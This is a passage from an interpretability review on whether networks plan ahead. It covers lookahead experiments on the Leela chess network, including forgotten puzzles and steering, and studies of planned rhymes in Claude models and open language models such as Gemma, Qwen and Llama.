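To test whether the network considers alternatives, Cruz selected positions in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and was at least 70% confident about the second and third moves of each line. One line had to be the principal variation and could not end in checkmate. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares so that patching could separate their effects. Of about 4.06 million Lichess puzzles, 609 met these criteria.

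Here, A is the main line and B is the alternative. Patching the target square of B's first move consistently made A's first move more likely, and vice versa. Patching the target square of B's third move also often made A's first move more likely. The altered boards were supposed to harm both lines, so the difference depended on which square Cruz patched. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one good line and varied by puzzle type, and each of the four groups Cruz plots contains only 36 to 111 puzzles.

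The way the network produces probabilities could explain part of this result, even though it looks like search. Suppose two moves, A and B, have equal scores and share all the probability, 50% each. If patching lowers B's score by 1 and leaves A's alone, A's probability rises to about 73% and its log odds rise by exactly 1, because probabilities have to add up to 100%. The experiment therefore shows that each first move depends on its own follow-up, but not that the network compares the two lines before the output.

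Cruz's results for L12H12 also suggest that the network processes the two lines separately. When both lines contain a capture followed by a move elsewhere, the head carries information from the third move to the first within each line, but no significant information between the lines. In puzzles Cruz constructed with two different mates, the head connected squares across the lines, but these positions were very unusual and the network didn't always play either mate.

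In the Sokoban agent, by contrast, Taufeeque and colleagues found the weights through which one route suppresses another. For Leela, the evidence supports two stored candidates, each with a follow-up that affects its chances of being chosen. If choosing the higher score at the output counts as comparison, this is search with two branches. But no experiment has shown that the network evaluates the position at the end of each line and chooses accordingly, as a chess engine's search does.

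### The case for multi-move patterns

Another objection applies even to a single line. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a September 2024 LessWrong forum post, argues that Leela has learned to recognise patterns that span several moves. The critic had already set out the idea in comments on Jenner and colleagues' post announcing their results.

On this account, the network first learns that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it learns exceptions, for instance that the move fails if a black knight on g2 guards h4, or if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check. Patching h4 would also harm this network's choice of move, even though it had not worked out the position after the rook move, and it would fail on an exception it had never seen. A network that looked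 ahead could handle the new exception by combining what it knows about bishops and blocked checks.

The critic's test compares Leela's choice of move with its predicted chance of winning. If Leela chooses the first move of a combination because it has computed the mate that follows, its value head should also predict a win. The predicted chance may stay low if Leela chooses the move only because it is typical of such positions.

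The critic collected 193,704 composed chess problems from the website of the German association Schwalbe. Composed problems differ from ordinary games and their solutions are meant to be hard to guess, so memorised patterns should help less. After the critic removed problems with invented rules, unsound solutions or more than one winning move, 1,895 remained, of which 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves.

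Leela chose the correct first move in slightly more than half of them. The other results didn't look like calculation:

- Leela solved deeper mates more often than shallow ones.
- For mates it solved, the predicted chance of winning averaged about 40%, whatever their depth. For those it missed, the average was about 30%.
- Even in solved problems, the predicted chance dropped to about zero when White was far behind in material, although every position was a win for White.

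The first result is weak evidence because, as the critic acknowledges, composers may give short problems more surprising first moves. The win predictions are stronger evidence, because a player who had seen a forced mate would not put the chance of winning at 40% or care much about missing pieces.

A researcher on the original study replied that the problems were probably too hard, so Leela would often choose the right first move because it looked natural, without calculating why it worked. The original study had filtered its puzzles with a weaker network to exclude such cases. The critic had considered doing the same, but expected readers to object to a test built from puzzles that are hard for transformers.

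This reply explains the low win predictions well, but it also implies that Leela can find the first move of a difficult combination without seeing the combination. In the puzzles chosen by Jenner and colleagues, however, disabling L12H12 also reduced the predicted chance of winning, so the value head did use some of the same information.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about what counts as lookahead. The critic thinks a network that learns a search algorithm should reach a point where it can discard much of its stored knowledge, and doubts that Leela has reached it. The paper's author expects that most of Leela's parameters do store knowledge and patterns, but sees no sharp boundary. A network trained on a rook's mate on h4 that a bishop can block might handle only that case, or it might also handle mates anywhere on the h column, then any mate by a rook, then mates by other pieces.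 Each step makes the mechanism more general, and the author guesses that Leela is somewhere in the middle.

Cruz's findings about L12H12 support that intermediate position, because the same head responds to one arrangement of moves at different points in a line. Cruz still says that the methods can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The critic also proposed training Leela further on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate, since a general lookahead algorithm should transfer to them. The author expected Leela to learn them faster than a new network would, but mainly through something closer to pattern recognition. Even this test might therefore not settle the question.

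The critic concluded that the results fit a mixture of patterns and occasional lookahead, but that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of Leela's strength. The author agreed that lookahead may contribute only a small part, but objected that hard composed problems were too narrow a basis for ruling out a larger contribution. That objection seems right, and it applies equally to the puzzles in the original study.

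### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues studied what the network would play if it stopped after each layer. Their method extends the logit lens, a technique for converting intermediate activations directly into an output. To read the move after layer 9, for example, they set the outputs of all later attention heads and MLPs to zero, keep the steps that rescale the residual stream in those layers, and pass the vectors of all 64 squares to the normal policy head. The method requires no training, which is useful here because a decoder trained to reproduce the final output would tend to hide differences between the middle layers and that output.

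The knight sacrifice on g6 shows how much the preferred move can change:

| After layer | Knight to g6 (correct) | Rook to c4 | Pawn to h4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1% | 69.4% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 0.0% |
| 9 | 14.7% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| 11 | 35.3% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 12 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| 13 | 33.2% | 0.3% | 17.7% |
| 14 (final) | 70.7% | 0.2% | 4.8% |

The rook move attacks Black's queen and leads until layer 8. The sacrifice overtakes it at layer 9 and gains strongly in layers 11 and 12. The rise in layer 12 fits the role of L12H12, although other components there also contribute. At layer 13 the sacrifice loses ground to a quiet pawn move, then recovers.

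To measure strength, Sandmann and colleagues let the moves read from different layers play against one another from 200 openings, with each side playing both colours. A fixed version of Leela's policy network provided the scale. These are some of the resulting Elo ratings (the standard measure of playing strength in chess):

| After | Rating |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
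| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2,268 |

The rating rises quickly up to layer 5, changes little until layer 10, and then more than doubles over the last four layers. Bots using the same moves on Lichess showed a similar pattern. The middle layers may still contribute, since they can store information that only later layers turn into a move. The third move's target square matters most around these layers.

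The ranking of the moves changes from layer to layer while the spread of probability over them stays roughly constant, so the changes also do not look like a gradual increase in confidence. In another puzzle, the top-ranked move goes from captures in the early layers to a queen check at layer 9, then a rook move at layer 12, and finally the correct knight sacrifice.

### Puzzles solved midway and lost

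In some puzzles, a middle layer ranks the right move first but the final output doesn't. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using the same kind of filter as the original lookahead study, they found 8,648 of them, alongside 23,601 puzzles that the network solves. They also required the full network to give the player's later moves more than 50% probability once the earlier moves had been played, so the network could continue the winning line after someone else had started it.

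Most of the lost moves are aggressive. About 87% of the puzzles involve a sacrifice, 76.9% of the correct moves give check, and 77.9% are captures. In 68.3% of cases, the network plays a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the lines end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

Finding the correct move in a middle layer isn't enough to show lookahead. Early layers favour captures, so if most correct moves in a puzzle set are captures, some layer will often pick the right move just by preferring captures. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the main tests for lookahead.

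One forgotten mate in two shows what they found. The final output gives the correct first move a probability of only 5.8%. Zeroing the L12H12 weight that connects the third move's target square to the first move's lowers this to 1.0%. In log odds, the change is from

ln(0.058/0.942) ≈ −2.8 to ln(0.010/0.990) ≈ −4.6,

a reduction of about 1.8. Most of the probability that the correct move still had depended on information about the mate, yet the network would have played another move in either case.

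In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, cutting this one weight did more damage than cutting the head's other 4,095 weights together. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The mechanism is therefore present and affects the probabilities.

Sandmann and colleagues also ran a narrower test of whether the middle layers found the move because of this mechanism. They took the forgotten puzzles in which patching showed lookahead and the correct move was still ranked first at layer 13. Cutting the L12H12 weight removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, so in those puzzles the temporary solution clearly depended on the connection. In the other 70%, it may have depended on other routes for the same information, or on simpler preferences for checks and captures.

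In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move is still ranked first after the last attention step, so the reversal must happen in the final MLP.

### Evidence that the network undervalues its solution

Sandmann and colleagues found that in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head gave a higher chance of winning to the position after the correct move than to the position after the move the network chose. The network can therefore usually rank the two moves correctly once each has been played. But this information may not have been available when the network chose, because evaluating each new position takes another forward pass, which starts one move further along the line.

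The training target usually does not explain why the network forgets a solution. The policy head learns to match the search rather than to solve puzzles, but when Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on each forgotten puzzle, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. In 77.5% of the puzzles, the moves read from layer 13 were closer to this target than the final output was, so the last layer usually made the output worse by the network's own training standard.

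Yet the last layer raises the rating by about 600 points. It must improve many more decisions than it spoils, and Sandmann and colleagues suggest that it applies a general preference for safe play that is usually right. To measure this, they used hand-written scores from an older version of the chess engine Stockfish for properties such as the safety of the player's own king. For each layer ℓ they calculated

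Δ*c*ℓ = Σ πℓ(*m*) · [*c*(after *m*) − *c*(now)],

summed over all legal moves *m*. Here πℓ(*m*) is the probability that layer ℓ gives the move, and *c* is the score. Suppose that one move raises king safety by 20 points and another lowers it by 30. With probabilities of 60% and 40%, the average change is zero. With 80% and 20%, it is +10, so the layer favours king safety more.

Early and middle layers gave more weight to threats against the opponent and an exposed enemy king, and later layers to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. This fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that the shift causes the lost solutions.

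### Steering against safe play

To test causation, Sandmann and colleagues used positions from ordinary play, not puzzles. For each property, they calculated the direction in the activations that would make the final output favour it more, then pushed the activations along or against that direction at different layers. The best setting was at layer 13, where they reduced the emphasis on limiting the opponent's threats.

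With this setting, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed in a general set of 10,000, and failed 129 it had previously solved. On held-out halves of the set, steering raised the solve rate from 88.6% to an average of 92.4%. With the same setting, the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Random vectors had much less effect, so the improvement depends on the direction of the steering vector.

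This is good evidence that a preference for safety helps keep the correct moves out of the output, but weaker evidence that the steering releases solutions lookahead had already found. Most correct moves in these puzzles are checks or captures, so making the network favor bolder moves would help even if it had not calculated anything. In the general set, the same steering solved 34.4% of the puzzles that *no* layer had solved, which suggests that part of the gain comes from boldness alone. The added vector was also half as long as a typical activation, which is large enough to raise the usual concern that steering puts the network in unnatural states.

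Sandmann and colleagues present the steering as a proof of concept and do not claim to know how the network implements the preference. They found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks too, but ran the causal tests on only one. For that network, it is well established that the move is removed in the last layer and that steering recovers it. Safety is a plausible main reason for the removal, but this has not been confirmed.

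### Depth, branching and control of the output

Leela's lookahead in these puzzles reaches the player's third turn fairly often, but extends only weakly to the fourth. It can include two candidate lines, but nobody has found a step that compares where they lead. The critic's results suggest the network probably has no general procedure for calculating mates, since such a procedure should have solved at least the shorter composed problems.

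The forgotten puzzles show that a network can have a working lookahead mechanism without acting on its output. The original experiments could not show this, because Jenner and colleagues tested only puzzles that the network solves. In Leela, information about future moves is one of several influences on the policy head, and a learned preference for safe play can outweigh it.

This also limits what researchers can infer from the network's moves, since it may have looked ahead even when it plays a wrong move, and it may find a right move by recognizing a pattern. Even if a probe finds the third move of a winning line, researchers can't tell from that whether the network will play the first. The full engine can often correct the network's mistake because its search tries the rejected move and evaluates the positions that follow. Sandmann and colleagues found that the engine solves forgotten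 puzzles if it has enough time, but needs more search when it starts from the final layer's preferences than from those of layer 13.

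## Planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Leela's network chooses each move in one forward pass, but a language model can carry a plan from one pass to the next. If it picks a rhyme before it starts a line of verse, that choice can influence every word of the line. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) investigates whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, chooses rhymes this way.

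### Two ways to write a rhyme

The second line of a couplet has to make sense and rhyme with the first. A model could choose each word to fit the ones before it and look for a rhyme only at the last word, or it could pick the rhyme word first and write a line that leads up to it.

The finished couplet rarely shows whether the model planned the rhyme or improvised it, because many half-written lines could end in several rhyming words. But the two methods should produce different circuits. If the model improvises, features for the right sound and features for the right meaning should combine at the end of the line and favour a word that has both. If it plans, features for the rhyme word should be active before the line begins and affect the words leading up to the rhyme.

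Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the researchers set out to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku did not plan its rhymes. This makes it less likely that the hope of finding a plan led them to see one in ambiguous features.

### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The prompt in the main example was a request for a rhyming couplet with the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line, generated by taking the most likely token at each step, was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

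Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to build a feature circuit for the word "rabbit". They traced influences backwards from the output and grouped related features by hand. Some of the most important features were active on the newline token after the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

The circuit starts at "it", the last word of the first line. Features there activate features for words that rhyme with "eet", "it" or "et", and these activate features at the line break for particular words, including "rabbit" and "habit". Other features favour words with an "ab" sound, which matches "grab". At the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features activate features that make the model output "rabbit". Since "rabbit" is the seventh word of the line, the model represented it seven words ahead.

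The line break is a convenient place to store a plan, because every position in the next line can attend to it and the newline itself carries little information. The path-finding transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues studied used commas in a similar way. Lindsey and colleagues also found important information stored at newlines and punctuation in other tasks, such as recognising harmful requests.

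The features for planned words seem to be used outside planning too. A "green" feature that the researchers found in another poem is also active when the word *green* appears in ordinary text, even if it is misspelt. The feature is part of a plan only when it is active before the word appears and later words depend on it.

This circuit describes the transcoder's approximation of the model, so it is only a hypothesis about the model itself. The researchers tested it by changing features in the original model.

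### Suppressing "rabbit" and injecting "green"

In the first tests, the researchers suppressed the features for the planned words or rhyme sounds at the line break, or injected features for other words and sounds. They then measured the probabilities of different last words. These changes strongly affected the last word, so the rest of the network uses these features.

When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and let the model write the whole line again, the line ended in "habit". This fits the circuit, in which "habit" was already active as a second candidate. But it doesn't rule out improvisation, because few words rhyme with "grab it", and a model that chose its rhyme only at the end of the line might also have produced "habit" with "rabbit" suppressed.

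Injecting "green" is a better test. The model then wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which does not rhyme with "grab it". A model that chose the last word only when it reached it, by sound and meaning, would have had little reason to choose "green". The features at the line break can therefore determine the last word, even when that word does not rhyme. This also suggests that rhyme matters mainly when the model selects candidate words, since the model did not restore the rhyme later in the line.

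To suppress a feature, Lindsey and colleagues generally set it to a negative multiple of its normal value instead of zero, which puts the network in a state it would probably not reach on its own. Their method also holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some of the effects on other features match the circuit automatically. For this reason, they consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence.

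### Steering at other positions

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether a strong push towards "green" would make the model write "green" wherever they applied it. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at one token at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break, although many of the other tokens are closer to the end of the line.

This rules out the explanation that the "green" feature simply makes *green* more likely as the next word. It also makes it unlikely that the change came from general damage to the network, because the same intervention elsewhere in the line would have done similar damage. The evidence comes mainly from injecting "green", which also failed at every other position. Suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features contributes little, because they are active only at the line break and there is nothing to suppress elsewhere.

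The result is consistent with later positions retrieving the planned word from the line break, but a circuit with frozen attention patterns can't show how they retrieve it.

### The effect on the word "like"

The evidence so far leaves open that the model might only have stored "rabbit" at the line break and retrieved it at the end of the line. The same thing happens in the *Austin* example, which Hanna and Ameisen do not count as planning.

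Lindsey and colleagues built a second circuit for the word "like", which comes three words before "rabbit", to find out whether the planned word also shaped the rest of the line. In this circuit, the same "rabbit" features at the line break activated features for comparisons, which normally precede phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model replaced "like" with a transition that suited "habit".

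This is direct evidence of backward planning. "Like" is a natural word after "His hunger was", so the model might sometimes write it without a plan, but the intervention shows that the planned word contributed to the choice here. The researchers also sampled the whole line 500 times for each intervention, and its sentence structure changed to fit the new ending.

### Two candidates at once

The model had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues count this as a sign of planning, because the model represents alternative rhymes and steering it towards one of them changes what it writes.

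It is less clear that the model searches among candidate rhymes. In the Sokoban agent, researchers identified the weights through which one route suppresses another. In Haiku, the experiments show that the model can use the second candidate when the first is weakened, but they do not test whether it works out what line each word would lead to and compares the results. "Rabbit" may have been more active from the start, perhaps because the first line mentions a carrot.

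The model can hold single words as candidates this way because each word can have its own features. Lindsey and colleagues note that a fixed set of features could not cover more complex plans, so the model would have to combine features to represent them. They leave open how it would do so.

### Injecting words into 25 poems

To see whether the result applied beyond one couplet, the researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If every poem received both words, that is 35 of 50 lines. They published these four poems as examples of success:

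| End of the first line | Normal ending | Ending with "green" injected | Ending with "rabbit" injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| gentle light | peaceful night | verdant green | lone white rabbit |
| raindrops fall | enchanting us all | wet and green | a timid hare |
| a reader's delight | a bibliophile's might | vibrant and green | bounce like a rabbit |
| named Claude | never flawed | helpful and green | chat like a rabbit |

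A poem about a bot named Claude would hardly ever end in "green" by chance, so even without a baseline, the 70% figure shows that intervening at the line break can control the ending of many couplets. The figure doesn't measure how often the model plans without intervention, because the researchers supplied the words.

The examples also suggest how the model adapts the rest of the line. Three of the four "rabbit" lines, including the one that ends in "hare", use a comparison with "like", which matches the comparison features in the original circuit. Three of the "green" lines put another adjective and "and" before the planned word. The model may therefore use a few standard ways to fit a word into a line, which would still be backward planning, but a fairly simple kind.

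One line ends in "hare" although the injected word was "rabbit", which suggests that the feature represents the word's meaning as well as the word itself. If the researchers counted such lines as successes, the rate for the exact word is somewhat below 70%.

### Why a missing feature does not show missing planning

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the model may not always plan, or that the transcoder may lack features for some of the words it plans.

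Suppose the model plans to end a line with *lantern*, but the transcoder has no feature for that word. The activations at the line break can still represent *lantern*, and later layers can still use it, but its influence would appear in the circuit only as part of an error term. The transcoder might also spread the word over several features that nobody recognises as belonging together. In both cases, the researchers would miss the planned word.

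The figure of one half therefore measures how often the method finds such a feature. The model may plan more often than that, or less often, because only interventions like those on the "rabbit" couplet can show that the model uses a feature the method finds.

Activation patching at the line break would not need a transcoder, but it requires access to the model's activations. Anthropic published feature circuits that readers can explore but has not released the model's weights, so outsiders cannot repeat the interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Maar et al. and Ma and Rui have instead looked for planned rhymes in open models.

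Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples, including this one, as existence proofs from a biased sample, and they estimate that their circuits give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Even when a circuit gives such insight, it covers only a small part of the computation. For instance, they found a feature in the late layers that is active just before "rabbit" but lowers the probability of that word. They suspect that it helps regulate the model's confidence but are unsure of its exact role.

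These limits mostly affect how widely the finding applies. The evidence for planning in the "rabbit" couplet itself is strong, because the changes at the line break altered both the last word and the words leading up to it.

### Planned rhymes in later Claude models

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in newer Anthropic models with a different method. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mainly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5 and uses the Jacobian lens, which assigns every token in the vocabulary a direction in the residual stream. Adding a little of a token's direction tends to make the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text.

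To find these directions, the researchers measured how small changes at one layer affect the final layer, at the same position and all later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 text samples to obtain a matrix *J* for each layer. For an activation **h**, the lens then calculates

softmax(*W* · norm(*J***h**)),

where norm rescales the vector and *W* is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final vectors into logits. The result is a ranked list of words. The logit lens works the same way but leaves out *J*, so it assumes that all layers represent words in the same format.

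In one example, the first line is "The soldier marched into the night", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight". At the start of the second line, the lens already showed "fight". The researchers then swapped the activation's "fight" and "light" coordinates and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Coordinates of 5 and 1, for example, would become 1 and 5. The model then ended the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

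The change from "coming" to "morning" is important because it fits the preceding word to the new ending, as backward planning requires. An effect on "light" alone would be unsurprising, since the lens is designed to find directions that make a model say a particular word. The intervention is probably gentler than the one on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because it exchanges two values already present in the activation and the old and new endings both rhyme with "night".

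However, Gurnee and colleagues made the swap at every token position, so the result doesn't show where the model stores the plan. Other evidence points to the line break again. Using a set of poems, they tested how well different lenses could find a planned rhyme there, and the Jacobian lens did substantially better than the logit lens. The tuned lens found almost none of the rhymes. It is trained to predict the model's next token, and around a line break that token gives little information about the rhyme. This supports the earlier point about missing features, because a method can fail to find a planned word that another method finds in the same activations.

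The Jacobian lens covers only single-token words, so it might show just a fragment of a longer rhyme word or miss it entirely. Its results are also mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

In a broader experiment, Gurnee and colleagues modified Claude Sonnet 4.5 by removing the ten most active lens directions at each position over a range of layers, sparing those for words the model was likely to output next. The modified model scored well below an unmodified Claude Haiku 4.5 at writing sonnets. Losing planned rhymes could be one reason, but translation and summarisation also suffered, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of planning.

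Work on the later models therefore adds one couplet with a successful intervention and a set of poems in which researchers could read the rhyme before the model wrote it. These results don't show how often the newer models plan, or whether they plan more than Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers have released their code, and others can apply the lens to open models, but only Anthropic can give the access needed to test Claude itself.

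## Rhyme planning in open language models

Anyone can download the weights of an open language model, so outside researchers can run the interventions that only Anthropic could run on Claude. Three papers from 2026 report such experiments on rhyming couplets, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism, present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. Ma and Rui find that only one of the models they tested, Gemma-3-27B, has a causally active planning site at the line break. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters plan little when they complete couplets.

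Much of the conflict comes from what the papers count:

| Effect that counts | Measured by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A change at the first line's last word changes the rhyme | All three papers | Found in nearly all models that can rhyme |
| A change at the line break changes the rhyme | Maar and colleagues, Ma and Rui | Pronounced only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma-3-27B |
| The words before the rhyme lead up to it | Maar and colleagues, Hanna and Ameisen | Above chance in all 23 models of the first paper, little sign of it in the Qwen-3 models of the second |

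The papers agree about the last word and, for the models they share, about the line break, but they disagree about the words before the rhyme, where they used quite different tests.

### Steering at the last word of the first line

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma2, Gemma3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. Some were base models, trained only to continue text, and others were trained further to follow instructions. For each of ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with *king*, they collected 105 first lines written by another language model. They used 85 of these lines to build steering vectors and kept 20 for testing.

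The steering vector is the difference between the mean activations for two rhyme families, multiplied by 1.5. The subtraction removes what the two sets of lines share, such as being the first line of a couplet, and leaves mainly their differences, including the rhyme sound. The researchers added the vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it. The model then wrote the second line without further steering. They tried every layer at both positions and kept the most effective combination for each model and pair of rhyme families.

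Steering at the last word worked in every model. In all but the models that rhymed worst, steered lines ended in the new rhyme family about as often as unsteered lines rhymed correctly. For the most capable models, a handful of example lines was enough to build a working steering vector. Choosing the best of many settings inflates these results a little, but it could hardly produce an effect this large.

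This does not yet show that the models choose a rhyme before they write the second line. To rhyme with *wing*, a model must represent how *wing* sounds. Changing that representation will change the rhyme even if the model uses it only at the end of the second line. Steering at the last word of the first line typically worked in the lower layers, which suggests that it often altered the model's representation of the word it had just read. This is forward planning by Maar and colleagues' definition, but we would expect the same result from a model that chooses its rhyme only at the end of the second line.

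The claim that planning is universal from 1 billion parameters also needs some qualification. One billion was the smallest size tested, so the results don't locate a threshold. Ma and Rui included a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, and replaced its activations at the last word with those from a line with a different rhyme. Only 1% of its second lines took the new rhyme, compared with 15% for Qwen3-1.7B. The small Qwen models are poor at rhyming, so they may do little rhyme planning for an intervention to redirect.

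Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, separately objects to comparisons between models because the same multiplier adds vectors of very different sizes. The mean difference vector between rhyme families had a length of 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B, 11.5 in Llama 3.2 3B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. Steering lowered the share of correct rhymes from 60% to 30% in Llama 3.2 3B but raised it by 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B.

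The lengths alone are weak evidence, because one model's activations may be much larger than another's. Jacopin also steered at a fixed layer, four-fifths of the way through each model, while Maar and colleagues searched for the best layer. The objection is a good reason not to rank models by how strongly they respond to steering. It weakens the basic finding much less, because activation patching also changes the rhyme and uses no multiplier.

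### Looking up the rhyme near the end of the line

Hanna and Ameisen traced when Qwen-3 models use the rhyme sound. They collected 985 first lines on 43 topics and had five models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, complete the couplets. The 14B model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% when counting couplets where only the vowels match, as in *craze* and *page*. The researchers then built feature circuits for up to 100 successful couplets per model.

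Qwen-3 14B followed the line "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The circuit shows little planning at the start of the second line. About halfway through that line, features that represent the approaching end of a line of poetry become active. They cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line, where other features mark the line's end and represent the *-ayed* sound. The heads copy the sound forward, which makes *laid* more likely.

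Hanna and Ameisen tested the attention step with interventions. Near the start of the second line, they amplified the features for an approaching line end, and all but the smallest model then rhymed more than two tokens early. Some lines rhymed several times, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they suppressed these features, fewer than 20% of the second lines rhymed in models above 0.6B, although all of these couplets had rhymed before the intervention. The sentences remained fluent, so the models had not simply broken down. Suppressing the features that mark the end of the first line had a similar effect.

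The model can therefore identify the rhyme sound early but keep that information at the end of the first line until it is used. This agrees with Ma and Rui's finding that Qwen3 models rely on the first line's last word throughout the second line.

To change the rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the original rhyme features at the end of the first line and amplified those from another couplet to seven times their normal values. In the larger models, about 40% of lines then ended in the new rhyme, or up to 60% if lines with matching vowels are also counted. Hanna and Ameisen call this forward planning, but the features represent a sound rather than a chosen word.

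### A rhyme copied to the line break

Claude 3.5 Haiku stores planned words at the line break, and Ma and Rui tested whether 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families do the same. They first trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyme word that the model would write at the end of the second line, on average eight tokens after the newline. They then tested the probes on another 200 couplets.

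The accuracy of a probe at the newline was compared with that of a probe one token later, and the largest gap in any layer was reported for each model. In Gemma-3, this gap grew steadily from 11 percentage points in the 1B model to 38 in the 27B model. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it was indistinguishable from zero in models of up to 8 billion parameters but clearly positive in the largest ones.

A probe can do well at predicting the rhyme word without finding a planned word. If the newline contains information about the *-ight* sound, the probe can guess *night* or *light* and will often be right. The probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses this information at later tokens.

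Ma and Rui therefore patched activations at the newline. They used pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, which had a similar meaning but a different sound. For instance, one line ended in "a sudden sense of fright" and the other in "a sudden sense of fear". They copied the newline activations from the *fear* run into the *fright* run and counted how often the second line rhymed with *fear*. The prompts already contained the first words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the patch could affect only the words that followed.

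These are the shares of lines that took the other rhyme when the researchers patched all layers at one position:

| Model | Last word | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma-3-27B is the only one of the 14 models in which replacing the information at the line break has a real effect on the rhyme. The largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models also have a clear probe gap at the line break, but the same replacement has almost no effect on their rhymes.

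### The shift near layer 30

Ma and Rui also patched Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time. In the early layers, patching the last word changed the rhyme very often and patching the newline did nothing. Around layer 30 of 62, patching the last word began to have much less effect and patching the newline began to have more. The newline's effect peaked at layer 33, where 63% of lines took the other rhyme (95% interval 48% to 78%).

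One would expect this pattern if attention heads copy the rhyme sound from the last word to the newline around layer 30. If the researchers patch in *fear* for *fright* at the last word in layer 10, the heads later copy the sound of *fear*, and the second line rhymes with it. The same patch in layer 40 comes too late, because the newline already holds the sound of *fright* and later tokens can read it from there. At the newline, a patch in layer 10 fails because the heads still copy the sound of *fright* there afterwards, while a patch in layer 33 works because it replaces the sound they have already copied.

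To find the heads responsible, Ma and Rui ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by their attention weight from the newline to the last word. The top three had weights of 0.95 to 0.99. Patching any single head, or the top three together, had no measurable effect, but patching the top five, all in layers 28 and 30, changed 46% of the rhymes. Perhaps the heads carry the same information, so the original sound survives unless most of them are patched.

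The researchers then used path patching to isolate the route from the last word through these heads to the newline. They changed only the last word, recorded the five heads' resulting outputs at the newline, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal run. This changed 57% of the rhymes. Replacing the newline's whole activation changed 63%, so patching the five heads reproduced about 90% of that effect. Patching the MLPs at the newline, heads that attend to the comma, or random sets of heads had no effect.

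The main patching results come from only five pairs of first lines. At layer 33, the share of changed rhymes ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. Twenty samples from each pair give a good estimate for that pair but little information about other rhymes, so the 63% figure is rough. The set of five heads comes from the same pairs and might also differ for other rhymes.

The evidence that the shift exists is much stronger. Ma and Rui repeated the comparison in the largest model of each family, using steering vectors for ten rhyme sounds and testing them on new first lines. In Gemma-3-27B, steering at the newline produced the intended rhyme in 85% to 95% of cases across layers 30 to 40. It had no noticeable effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

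### A second model that uses the line break

Ma and Rui suggest that this kind of planning site depends on a particular scale and architecture. But they tested no Gemma 2 models, and Maar and colleagues had already found that steering at the newline had a pronounced effect in both Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The two papers therefore agree about Gemma 3 27B, but the result for Gemma 2 9B shows that it is not the only open model that uses the line break.

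It is still unknown why only some models use the newline this way. Size alone can't explain it, since Gemma2 9B does and Llama-3.1-70B does not. Neither can instruction tuning, because Maar and colleagues found the effect in the base versions of both models. Gemma models treat the comma and newline as separate tokens, while Qwen and Llama models merge them, which might leave more room at Gemma's newline for other information. But the smaller Gemma-3 models also separate them and don't use the newline this way.

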